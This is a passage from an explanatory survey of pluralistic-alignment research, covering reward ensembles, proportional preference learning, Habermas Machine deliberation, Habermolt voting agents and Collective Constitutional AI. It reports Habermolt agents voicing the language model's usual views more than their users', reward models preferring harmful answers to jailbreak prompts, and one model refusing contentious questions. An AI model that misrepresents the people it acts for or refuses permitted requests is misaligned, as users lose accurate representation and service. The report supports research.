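In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues replace the single reward model with a small group of weighted reward models, called an ensemble. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers, the models that score the first higher have a total weight equal to the share of people who prefer it. For example, if 60% of people prefer answer y to answer z, the models that score y higher should have a total weight of 0.6.

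In principle, an ensemble of a few reward functions is enough to approximate how a population's preferences are split. Suppose we draw k people at random and weight their reward functions equally. If a share p of the population prefers y, the expected squared error of the sampled share is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some ensemble of eight members must therefore have an average squared error of at most about 0.031, or a typical gap of at most 18 percentage points between its share and the population's.

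Since nobody knows people's reward functions, the training method adds members one at a time. In the 60–40 example, a first member that prefers y predicts that y will get 100% of the vote, which is 40 points too high. Training the second member on this error pushes it towards z. Weighting the two members 0.6 and 0.4 then matches the vote exactly. The method readjusts all the weights after each addition.

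Halpern and colleagues trained eight reward models on each of four datasets, starting from Llama-3-8B, a fairly small language model. Three of the datasets contain judgements by people. The fourth, PersonalLLM, contains judgements generated by other reward models, so its disagreement is artificial. The last column below gives the calculated size of the average majority if judges on panels of about the same size chose by tossing coins.

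| Dataset | Judges | Average number per comparison | Average majority | Average majority from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | People | 4 | 63% | 69% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 3.5 | 74% | 69–75% |
| Reddit TL;DR | People | 7.6 | 84% | About 65% |
| PersonalLLM | Reward models | 10 | 76% | 62% |

The baseline always predicted 100% for the majority's choice, which is the best a single reward model can do if it must predict either 0% or 100% for each comparison. On all four datasets, ensembles of two to four members came closer than this baseline to the observed vote shares for new prompts. The gains tapered off at around six members.

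This baseline is easy to beat when people are closely divided. If the majority's share is p, always siding with the majority gives a squared error of (1 − p)², while always predicting 50% gives (p − ½)². The first error exceeds the second by ¾ − p. Two reward models with exactly opposite preferences and equal weights always predict 50%, so they would beat the baseline whenever the average majority is below 75%, without having learned anything about people. The average majority is below 75% in MultiPref and, narrowly, in HelpSteer2. The result on Reddit TL;DR, where people compared summaries, is better evidence, because the same pair's error there would be 0.09 higher than the baseline's.

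An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 60–40 split, but the baseline doesn't take this ability into account. However, a single score can't provide several consistent rankings, each of which could be used to train a separate language model.

With only three or four votes per comparison, it is hard to tell whether people disagree with each other or are each unsure. As the coin-toss column shows, the majorities in HelpSteer2 are about as large as coin tosses would produce. Those in MultiPref are smaller still, perhaps because of how the researchers selected comparisons or handled ties. An ensemble that matches such votes may present people's uncertainty as opposing viewpoints.

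To see whether the members differed, Halpern and colleagues had them rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts. The rankings were distinct, though they were most alike for Reddit TL;DR. In one hand-picked example, five members each chose their favourite answer to whether the Bible is based on facts. All five answers were cautious and neutral, differing mainly in tone and emphasis. The researchers didn't train a language model on any of the reward models, and they measured agreement with votes, not welfare.

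A developer could use the ensemble by training one language model per member and picking among them at random according to the weights. Like random dictatorship, this gives minorities a share of the answers but puts no limit on worst-case distortion.

### Giving each favourite its share

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim for a more specific kind of proportionality, where an answer's probability reflects the share of people who like it best. Pairwise votes don't reveal these shares. In the original nurses' profile, four nurses like roster A best, two like B and three like C. But every head-to-head result would be the same if three nurses ranked the rosters A, B, C, two ranked them B, C, A, two ranked them C, B, A, one ranked them B, A, C, and one ranked them C, A, B. Each roster would then be the favourite of three nurses.

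The votes do set an upper limit on each roster's number of supporters, meaning the people who like it best. A's supporters vote for it in every contest, so there can't be more of them than the votes A gets in its worst contest. The limits are 4 for A, 5 for B and 3 for C. Kim and colleagues' method makes the probabilities proportional to these limits, which gives A 33%, B 42% and C 25%. In both versions of the ward, each roster's probability is at least 75% of its supporters' share of the voters.

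The method can't guarantee proportionality for every population, because with M options, no method that uses only pairwise shares can guarantee more than a fraction 2/M of it, or a tenth with 20 options. The method does limit manipulation, since a group with a share w of the population can't push its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting its preferences. A third of the nurses, for example, could never push their favourite's probability above two thirds.

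The setting β moves the method towards majority rule by multiplying each option's weight by e^(βu), where u is the option's vote share in its worst head-to-head contest. Setting β to 0 leaves the method unchanged. As β grows, the method increasingly favours the option with the highest u, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

Kim and colleagues first tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset. They drew 100,000 comparisons from these rankings in each of 50 runs. The table shows the lowest relative share of any option, where relative share is an option's probability divided by the share of people who rank it first. A value of 1 would mean perfect proportionality.

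| Method | Win rate against a random film | Lowest relative share |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional, β = 0 | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Proportional, largest β | 77.8% | 0 |

This comparison used disagreements between real people but no language model. The win rate also favours RLHF by construction, because it is a rescaled Borda count. The comparison therefore can't test the theorem that Nash learning has lower worst-case distortion.

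The researchers also measured how much a group could raise its favourite's probability by misreporting its preferences. The average gain was 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning, and less than 0.1 under the proportional method with β = 1.

They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on three kinds of constructed disagreement. In the first, 1,000 artificial people ranked ten colours. In the other two, an artificial population was split 80% to 20%, in one test over whether answers should suit a schoolchild or a PhD student, and in the other over whether answers should be friendly or unfriendly. GPT-4.1 wrote the example answers and later classified the trained model's output. The baseline was DPO, which trains directly on comparisons.

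| Test | Win rate, proportional (β = 0) | Win rate, DPO | Lowest relative share, proportional | Lowest relative share, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 61.6% | 85.7% | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Expertise | 76.1% | 77.0% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Style | 84.0% | 84.8% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The win rates compare each trained model with the model before training. In the style test, the proportional method served the minority somewhat better, with little downside. The high win rates suggest that the minority was the worse-served group. If so, about 10% of the proportional method's answers were unfriendly, compared with 7.6% under DPO. In the expertise test, the corresponding figures were 2.9% and 2.6%.

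With just two options, the proof implies exact proportionality, so the minority should have got 20% both times. Kim and colleagues say that classification by GPT-4.1 adds noise. The penalty for drift may also have kept the model close to its starting behaviour, and a model trained as an assistant is unlikely to be rude unprompted. The proof applies to the ideal probabilities and does not show that training reaches them.

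### Trained results of Nash learning

In simple self-play, only the average policy over many rounds approaches the Nash-learning solution, and computing that average for a language model takes a lot of computing resources. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Munos and colleagues, therefore proposes Nash-MD, an algorithm in which the current policy competes against a mixture of itself and the starting model. When the possible answers can be listed, the final policy converges to the solution of a version of the game that penalizes drift from the starting model, so no averaging is needed. A variant called Nash-EMA uses a moving average of the model's past parameters.

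Munos and colleagues trained several models to summarise texts from the TL;DR dataset. Their experiments are a reasonable test of whether the algorithm works on a language model, but a weak one of how it handles disagreement. People agreed more about summaries than about anything else in the human datasets Halpern and colleagues used, and a method designed for majority cycles has little to correct if most people prefer the same summary.

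Later self-play methods include Self-Play Preference Optimization and Direct Nash Optimization. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues groups them with Nash learning because they also seek an equilibrium. *Language Alignment via Nash-learning and Adaptive feedback* (Azarafrooz and Faal, 2024) describes a system that aligns itself without human judges or a dataset of human preferences. Such a system may learn to write better answers, but its training includes no disagreements between users for it to resolve.

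Among these experiments, only the film test applied Nash learning to people with known, conflicting rankings. Kim and colleagues left Nash learning out of their language-model tests because it doesn't support training on a fixed set of comparisons. Its advantage in worst-case welfare is a mathematical result, which none of these experiments tested on a trained language model.

### A spread of scores instead of one

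The idea of measuring disagreement within a reward model goes back to 2023, when Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible utilities. One version describes this range by a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts that answer a beats answer b with probability

Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of utility values.

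Suppose a chatbot can give a safe and useful answer (E), a safe but poor one (P), or a very helpful but dangerous one (H). Half the judges consider only helpfulness and rank H first, while the other half consider only safety and rank H last. H therefore gets 50% of the votes against each of the others, although E beats P 92% of the time. If each answer has a single score, H cannot tie with both E and P. If each answer instead has a distribution of scores, with a mean of 1 and standard deviation of 1 for E, −1 and 1 for P, and 0 and 10 for H, the formula predicts 92% for E against P, 54% for E against H, and 46% for P against H. The large standard deviation reflects the judges' disagreement about H.

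Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise a whole dataset with r², the variance of the means divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within answers. In the example, r² is 0.5 for E and P alone and 0.02 when H is included. A low r² suggests that something missing from the model's input, such as who is judging, strongly affects the votes.

The experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about chatbot answers. Judges were instructed to choose the more helpful and honest answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The judges were real, but the conflict came from combining the two sets of instructions. With the mean-and-deviation version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on both together. With the fixed list of values, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the conflict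 without any information about which instruction applied. The figures are only comparable within a version, because 0.53 was the result for the combined data in one and for the harmlessness data alone in the other.

The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. One answer in each pair was safe and the other was harmful. They also tested a cautious scoring method that uses the 1st percentile of each answer's range of scores instead of the mean.

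| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with human judgements of helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

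Estimating a spread helped only when the researchers also used the cautious score. Without that score, both new models chose the harmful answer more often than the ordinary model did. Using it cut the rate to 13.4% in the best case, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness. These figures measure how the reward models chose between prepared answers, not how a chatbot trained on those scores would behave or how much its users would benefit.

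Caution suits this case because the objection to H is that it could do serious harm. Caution would work badly for information about the Pell Grant, because the low end of the range reflects the users who find that information slightly annoying, not the minority who need it. In the example with three answers, the 1st percentiles are about −1.3 for E, −3.3 for P and −23.3 for H. A cautious system would therefore choose a useless answer over a controversial one, even if the controversy were harmless.

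### Whether training amplifies majority views

If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, RLHF and Nash learning without a penalty for drift both give that answer every time. Kim and colleagues point out that if a few votes moved to the other side, both methods would always give the other answer instead. Nash learning's guarantee on distortion doesn't stop it from always giving the answer that a bare majority prefers.

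Researchers call it preference collapse when a trained model concentrates on a few highly rewarded answers. The survey by Halpern and colleagues cites several studies in which training amplified majority views or reduced the variety of answers. In Kim and colleagues' tests of DPO, about 92% of answers in the style test and 97% in the expertise test apparently matched the preference of an 80% majority. In their colour test, the worst-served group's favourite had almost no chance of being chosen. The style and expertise figures may partly reflect the starting model's habits as well as the effect of training.

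Developers can amplify the majority's preferences even before they train a reward model, by reducing the votes to majority labels. Training on the original vote shares avoids this, but the last step can still remove the minority's answers if it optimizes strongly enough for the highest score.

### Whether averaging works well enough

A developer could reply that averaging gives most people what they want. If every comparison splits 84 to 16, as the Reddit summaries do on average, always giving the majority's answer satisfies 84% of people. Giving each answer as often as people prefer it satisfies 73% (0.84² + 0.16²). For a 63–37 split, the figures are 63% and 53%. The survey by Halpern and colleagues cites a 2026 paper by Oko and colleagues whose title calls RLHF "a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

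Suppose each person's utility for an answer is the population average plus a personal deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if these deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, such as a normal distribution, averaging produces fitted scores that rank the answers by average utility. Intuitively, no answer then has a small group of unusually passionate supporters or opponents whose strength of feeling would not show in the votes.

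Kim and colleagues built their colour test this way. Each colour had an average utility, and each artificial person's utility for it was that average plus independent noise of the same size. With enough people and data, ordinary RLHF should therefore rank the colours correctly by average utility. The proportional method spread its choices over less popular colours, so it probably lowered average welfare while giving more people a chance of getting their favourite. The researchers knew the artificial people's utilities and could have measured the effect on welfare directly, but they reported win rates and proportionality.

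The Pell Grant example does not meet the condition because opinions about the grant vary much more in strength than opinions about other content. The helpfulness and harmlessness data do not meet it either, since the two instructions conflict most over answers that are both useful and dangerous. Distributional preference learning could help developers decide when to average preferences, because averaging is more likely to be safe when the estimated spread is similar for every answer. If a few answers have a much wider spread, a developer has reason to ask users how much those answers matter to them before training on the average.

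High average agreement doesn't show who is in the minority. With an average majority of 84%, each user might be outvoted about one time in six, which most people might accept, or the same sixth of users might lose every time. A developer can tell these cases apart only by linking each person's answers across questions.

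## Experiments in which models of group members vote on shared statements

The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, helps small groups agree on a written statement about a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. People criticise the system's statement, and it writes another. Nobody could respond to the result in the training experiments, which used judgements that people had already given. The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people who deliberate under ideal conditions would come to agree. Like SDM's 2020 proposal, it combines predictions of individuals' preferences with voting and repeated rounds.

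### From private opinions to a group statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, studied groups of about five people who never talked to one another. Each discussion took about 15 minutes:

1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion, 65 words on average.
2. A language model drafts 16 statements based on the opinions.
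3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the winner. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has four winners.
4. The participants rank the four winners themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
5. Each participant writes a critique of that statement. The system drafts new statements that take the critiques into account, and the predicted vote and the real vote take place again.
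6. The participants say whether they prefer the first winner or the revised one.

The second model is a single network that reads a person's opinion and scores a statement on her behalf. The researchers trained it on other participants' rankings, using the Bradley–Terry model. It can therefore represent someone who has written only one paragraph, whereas each stakeholder in the food-rescue project answered roughly 100 questions. But if two people write the same opinion, it predicts the same ranking for both, even if only one would compromise.

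The researchers removed parts of the system and found that the predicted vote contributed most to participants' approval. Their specially trained models also did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that they prompted without further training.

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier system that also predicted how much each person would like a draft. It combined the predicted ratings directly, and participants preferred its statements to the best human-written opinions more than 65% of the time. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bakker and colleagues tried several ways of combining the ratings, from weighting everyone equally to considering only the person predicted to like the draft least. The Habermas Machine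 uses rankings instead, because combining ratings assumes that strength of preference can be compared between people, and it may reward those who exaggerate.

### The Schulze rule

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze rule, which can pick a winner even when majorities form a cycle. Suppose four nurses rank the rosters in the order A, B, C, three rank them C, A, B, and two rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 7 votes to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4.

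The rule finds chains of majority wins from one option to another. A chain is as strong as its weakest win, and the strength of a win is measured here by the number of votes for the winning side.

| Pair | Strongest chain from the first to the second | Strongest chain back |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A beats B: 7 | B beats C, C beats A: 5 |
| A and C | A beats B, B beats C: 6 | C beats A: 5 |
| B and C | B beats C: 6 | C beats A, A beats B: 5 |

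One option ranks above another if its chain to that option is stronger than the chain back. The order is therefore A, B, C, and A wins even though five nurses prefer C. If an option beats all the others head-to-head, making it a Condorcet winner, the Schulze rule always elects it because no chain of wins can lead to it.

The researchers chose this rule because exact copies of an option don't split its support, as they can under plurality voting. This is guaranteed only if every voter ranks the copies next to each other. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) cites an election in which near-copies change the result.

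### Whether people preferred the statements

The researchers compared the Habermas Machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. In each group, one randomly chosen member acted as the mediator and wrote a statement for the other five. The mediators were not professionals, but they received training and could earn a bonus if the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words compared with 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

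Only 439 of the article's 5,734 participants took part in this comparison, although the abstract gives the total alongside the result. The comparison also had no critique phase, so it tested the quality of the machine's first statements, not the repeated process. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. They saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

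In other experiments, with three sets of groups totalling 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of cases. Another experiment tested whether this was only because they had spent time criticising the first statement. Its 245 participants all wrote critiques and then ranked revised statements, some of which came from a version of the machine that had not seen the critiques. They preferred the statements that used their critiques, so the content of the critiques made a difference.

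### Whether groups agreed more

Participants rated their position on each issue before and after the discussions. The researchers measured agreement in a group as the percentage of members on one side minus the percentage on the other. A group of five that splits 3–2 scores 20, and one that splits 4–1 scores 60. The average score rose by about 8 points. Since one member moving from the smaller side to the larger adds 40 points, this is equivalent to about one person changing sides in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share of discussions with everybody on the same side rose from 23% to 39%.

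In a further experiment, 372 people rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and agreement did not increase, so reading other people's views doesn't explain the increase seen with group statements. But in an exploratory analysis, views converged similarly when people had preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's, so the benefit may come from mediation in general.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that these results can't show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the machine just found wording that everyone could accept. The participants' reports fit both explanations. They said their view had moved towards the group's in 30% of cases and had not changed in 60%. In 67% of cases, they thought the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did. So in at least 27% of cases, a participant reported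 no change of view but still preferred the group statement. The statement may have put her view better than she had, or it may have been vague enough to fit what she already thought.

Vague agreement would do little to help the ward. Even if all nine nurses endorsed a statement that rosters should balance stability with flexibility, four of them might still want roster A. Nobody's interests would have changed, and the hospital would still need a rule for choosing a roster.

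A related criticism is that consensus is the wrong aim. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus, while Palomo Hernández argues that the system's training data and aggregation method build in a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can also record what a group disagrees about, and that the system's output should inform later negotiations or votes without binding anyone. This answers the objection if the group has another way to decide, but if an AI system acted directly on the winning statement, the machine's wording would become the decision.

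### What happens to minority views

To measure the minority's influence, the researchers used a program to place each text on a scale from disagreement to agreement. They then estimated which mixture of the majority's and minority's opinions best matched the group statement's position on that scale. The minority made up 29% of the group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the revised one.

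If the majority's opinions are at +1 on the line and the minority's at −1, these weights move the statement from 0.42 to 0.28, closer to the middle but still on the majority's side. The measure is fairly coarse because the positions of people's written opinions explain only 41% of the variation in their ratings.

Although the statements moved towards the minority, participants moved somewhat towards the majority. In discussions that began with a disagreement, the majority side grew in 29–32% of cases and the minority side in 20–26%. The researchers found no sign that groups moved further towards the majority when more of the statements favoured it.

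Chooi and colleagues object that these figures are averages and that the Schulze rule gives minorities no protection. Suppose five people rank three statements in the order X, Y, Z and four rank them Y, Z, X. The rule picks X, although four people like it least and everyone ranks Y first or second.

Chooi and colleagues propose choosing a statement from the proportional veto core, the set of statements that no group of voters can block. Alamdari and colleagues also applied this core to whole policies. A group with a share t of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than a share 1 − t of the possible statements to it. In the example, the four opponents of X are 44% of the voters, so they can block X because they prefer two thirds of the statements to it, which is more than 56%. Everyone else's second choice, Y, is the only statement that nobody can block.

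This protection depends on what the language model tends to write. Suppose 60% of its drafts are versions of X, 20% are versions of Y, and 20% are versions of Z. The four opponents then prefer only 40% of the drafts to X, so they can no longer block it. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of drafts must be broadly acceptable to the voters.

They also ask whether 16 drafts are enough. Suppose we make blocking harder by requiring a group to prefer more than 1 − t + ε of all possible drafts. If ε is about 0.17, their proof implies that 16 independent drafts have at least a 95% chance of including one that no group can block. Identifying such a draft can take far more drafts, because the number needed to identify one grows roughly as 1/ε², while the number needed to include one grows in proportion to 1/ε.

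The paper's sampling method generates a large set of drafts, then asks randomly chosen people to each remove their least favourite remaining draft until one is left. The number of questions doesn't depend on population size. In simulations with preferences that ChatGPT generated for fictional people, the Schulze rule and plurality sometimes picked statements that a group could block even with a large ε. Language models that wrote a common-ground statement directly did well, but when they were poorly matched to the population, they did much worse than the sampling method.

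### Who takes part

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. Only 200 were a representative sample of the UK population, although *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes all 5,734 as one. These 200 took part in a virtual citizens' assembly, which held three weekly sessions on nine questions. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) reports that they worked in groups of four or five and rated each statement for both agreement and quality.

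The assembly reproduced the main increase in agreement. Because every group discussed the same questions, the researchers could also check whether different groups moved in the same direction:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
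| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net-zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was clearer for the first two changes than for the other three. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly had no expert testimony, which real citizens' assemblies usually provide, and the team that built the machine also ran the assembly.

People who distrust AI may refuse to take part, so a system could represent every participant fairly and still leave them out. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. The system may also represent some participants less well than others, because the model that predicts rankings may make more mistakes about people who write in non-standard English. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants their predicted rankings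 so that they can correct them.

Tessler and colleagues also assumed in their experiments that people write honest opinions. Since the revised statements gave extra weight to the minority, a participant with a mild reservation might gain influence by pretending to oppose the whole position. The researchers call for tests of such strategies. *Computation and Deliberation*, an article on the Communications of the ACM website, criticizes their use of private, written exchanges and argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues agree that people who never meet may build less trust, but they think privacy makes it easier to be frank.

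To include more people, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine the statements within each group of ten tables, and then combine the ten results. This would make the process easier to check, but it could increase the influence of a well-placed minority. If every stage followed the majority, a position could win with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six groups, or 216 of the 1,000 residents. Nobody has shown how closely the machine's compromises would follow this pattern.

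### Agents that vote for absent users

The Habermas Machine needs people to write opinions and to rank and criticise group statements in every discussion. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where software agents do this for them. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. It can join discussions while she is away, write an opinion for her, propose group statements and rank the statements of other agents. The website uses the Schulze rule to pick the current winning statement, and recalculates the result whenever someone adds a statement or edits a ranking.

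Habermolt is closer to the 2020 proposal in some ways and further from it in others:

| | SDM's proposal | Habermas Machine | Habermolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about a person | Actions and approvals | A written opinion and a critique | Notes from interviews |
| Who casts the ballots | Proxies | Predicted rankings first, then the people themselves | Agents |
| What changes between votes | The ballots | The statements, after people's critiques | Statements, opinions and rankings |
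| Tactical voting | Proxies learn it | Not part of the prediction | Not part of the design |
| When it ends | When there is a clear winner | After one round of critiques | No fixed end |

In SDM's proposal, the preferences and options are fixed while the proxies look for better ballots. In the Habermas Machine, people can reject the wording, change their minds and get new options. The Habermas Machine's results therefore show that feedback from people can improve a statement, but not whether tactical proxies would settle on a good one.

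By May 2026, Habermolt had 159 agents, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. Low and colleagues used a program that represents meaning as vectors to measure how similar the opinions within a discussion were. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote on their own and 0.649 for those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same four words. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. The agents may therefore have been expressing the language model's usual views more than their users', though only 33 opinions came from topic interviews.

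Users could correct their agents, but few did. Of the 91 users whose agents ran on the website and had submitted an opinion, only 8 had revised one. Correcting an agent's notes affects what it writes in future, but not the opinions it has already submitted elsewhere. The records also contain only one ranking per agent in each discussion, so there is little evidence about what happens when agents keep reconsidering their votes.

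How the website handles new statements can also affect the winner. Until an agent has ranked a new statement, the website inserts it in the middle of that agent's ranking. Suppose the nurses' agents have ranked rosters A, B and C as in the original profile, and someone adds D. If the website puts D second on every ballot, D beats A by 5 to 4, B by 7 to 2 and C by 6 to 3, so it would win before any agent had considered it. The agents could correct this by ranking D later, but only if they return.

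Low and colleagues compared Habermolt's method with nine others on ten discussions, using two language models as judges. One judge rated Habermolt's winning statement as representing the agents better than a simple AI summary in 62% of comparisons, and the other did in 93%. Asking the summary model to be specific produced statements that a policymaker could act on more easily. The first judge rated these as more representative than the simple summary in only 26% of comparisons, but the second did in 87%. No users rated the specific statements.

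Low and colleagues also cite Jarrett and colleagues (2025), who define a good representative as one that leads to the same group outcome as the person would. This test is useful for a group of five, but in a large group one person rarely changes the outcome, so even an agent that voted at random would usually pass.

### A set of statements in proportion to the population

A group may not have to settle on one statement. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues developed a method that produces several, so that each large enough subgroup with a shared view gets one that represents it. A hospital ward could use these statements to find out what its nurses want before anyone drafts a roster.

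Suppose 100 people will get five statements. The method assigns 20 people to each statement. It guarantees that no group of 20 people would all rate another statement at or above some level while all rating their assigned statements below that level. This must hold for every statement that anyone could write, not just those on a list.

The proof assumes that a language model can answer two kinds of query perfectly. In a discriminative query, the model must predict how highly a given person would rate a given statement. In a generative query, it must produce the statement whose 20th-highest rating, among people not yet assigned a statement, is as high as possible. The method assigns that statement to the 20 people who rate it highest, then repeats the generative query with the remaining people.

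To see why this works, suppose 20 people would all rate some other statement at 6 or higher but rate their assigned statements below 6. When the first of them got a statement, all 20 were still available, so the query could have returned the one they all rate at 6 or higher. The statement it returned must therefore have had a 20th-best rating of at least 6, so the person who got it rates it at 6 or higher. This contradicts the assumption.

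In the first pilot, on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 participants felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented by the five statements. In a trial on abortion policy, reported in a later version of the paper, 84 of 100 US residents felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented. These results suggest that the method can work with real opinions, but they don't test the guarantee, because nobody can check every possible statement. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extends the proofs to queries with approximate answers and to a limit on the statements' total length.

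Chooi and colleagues point out that this approach can satisfy minorities without finding common ground in any one statement. It avoids the bland wording that a single consensus statement may need. But if the five statements recommend different rosters, the ward still has to choose one roster.

### Votes on the principles that train a model

While the experiments above produced statements for people to read, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, used a public vote to change how a language model behaves. It builds on constitutional AI, in which a language model compares responses according to written principles and developers use its judgements for training. Halpern and colleagues point out that choosing these principles is itself a preference aggregation problem.

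About 1,000 US adults proposed principles and voted on one another's proposals on Polis, an online discussion platform. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorted the participants into groups with similar voting patterns. The researchers then favoured statements with high support in every group, which they measured by multiplying the groups' approval rates. For example, if two groups of equal size approve one statement by 90% and 30%, its score is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A statement that both approve by 60% has the same average support but a score of 0.36. (The actual formula also adjusts for small numbers of votes.)

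The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing responses. They then trained one model on these public principles and another on principles written by its developer, Anthropic. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions the researchers tested, such as age and disability. The two models did about equally well on language and maths tests, and people rated them about equally helpful and harmless. On contentious topics, the public model was more likely to reframe the question positively, while the other tended to refuse.

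This shows that public votes can change a model without making it noticeably less capable. The tests don't show whether the participants would prefer the resulting model, or whether it serves their conflicting interests better. The selection rule left out the principles that divided the groups, including opposing views on whether AI should put the common good above individual liberty. Even if everyone approves of giving people useful information and of preventing harm, separate votes on these two principles don't determine which should take priority when a user asks a dangerous question.
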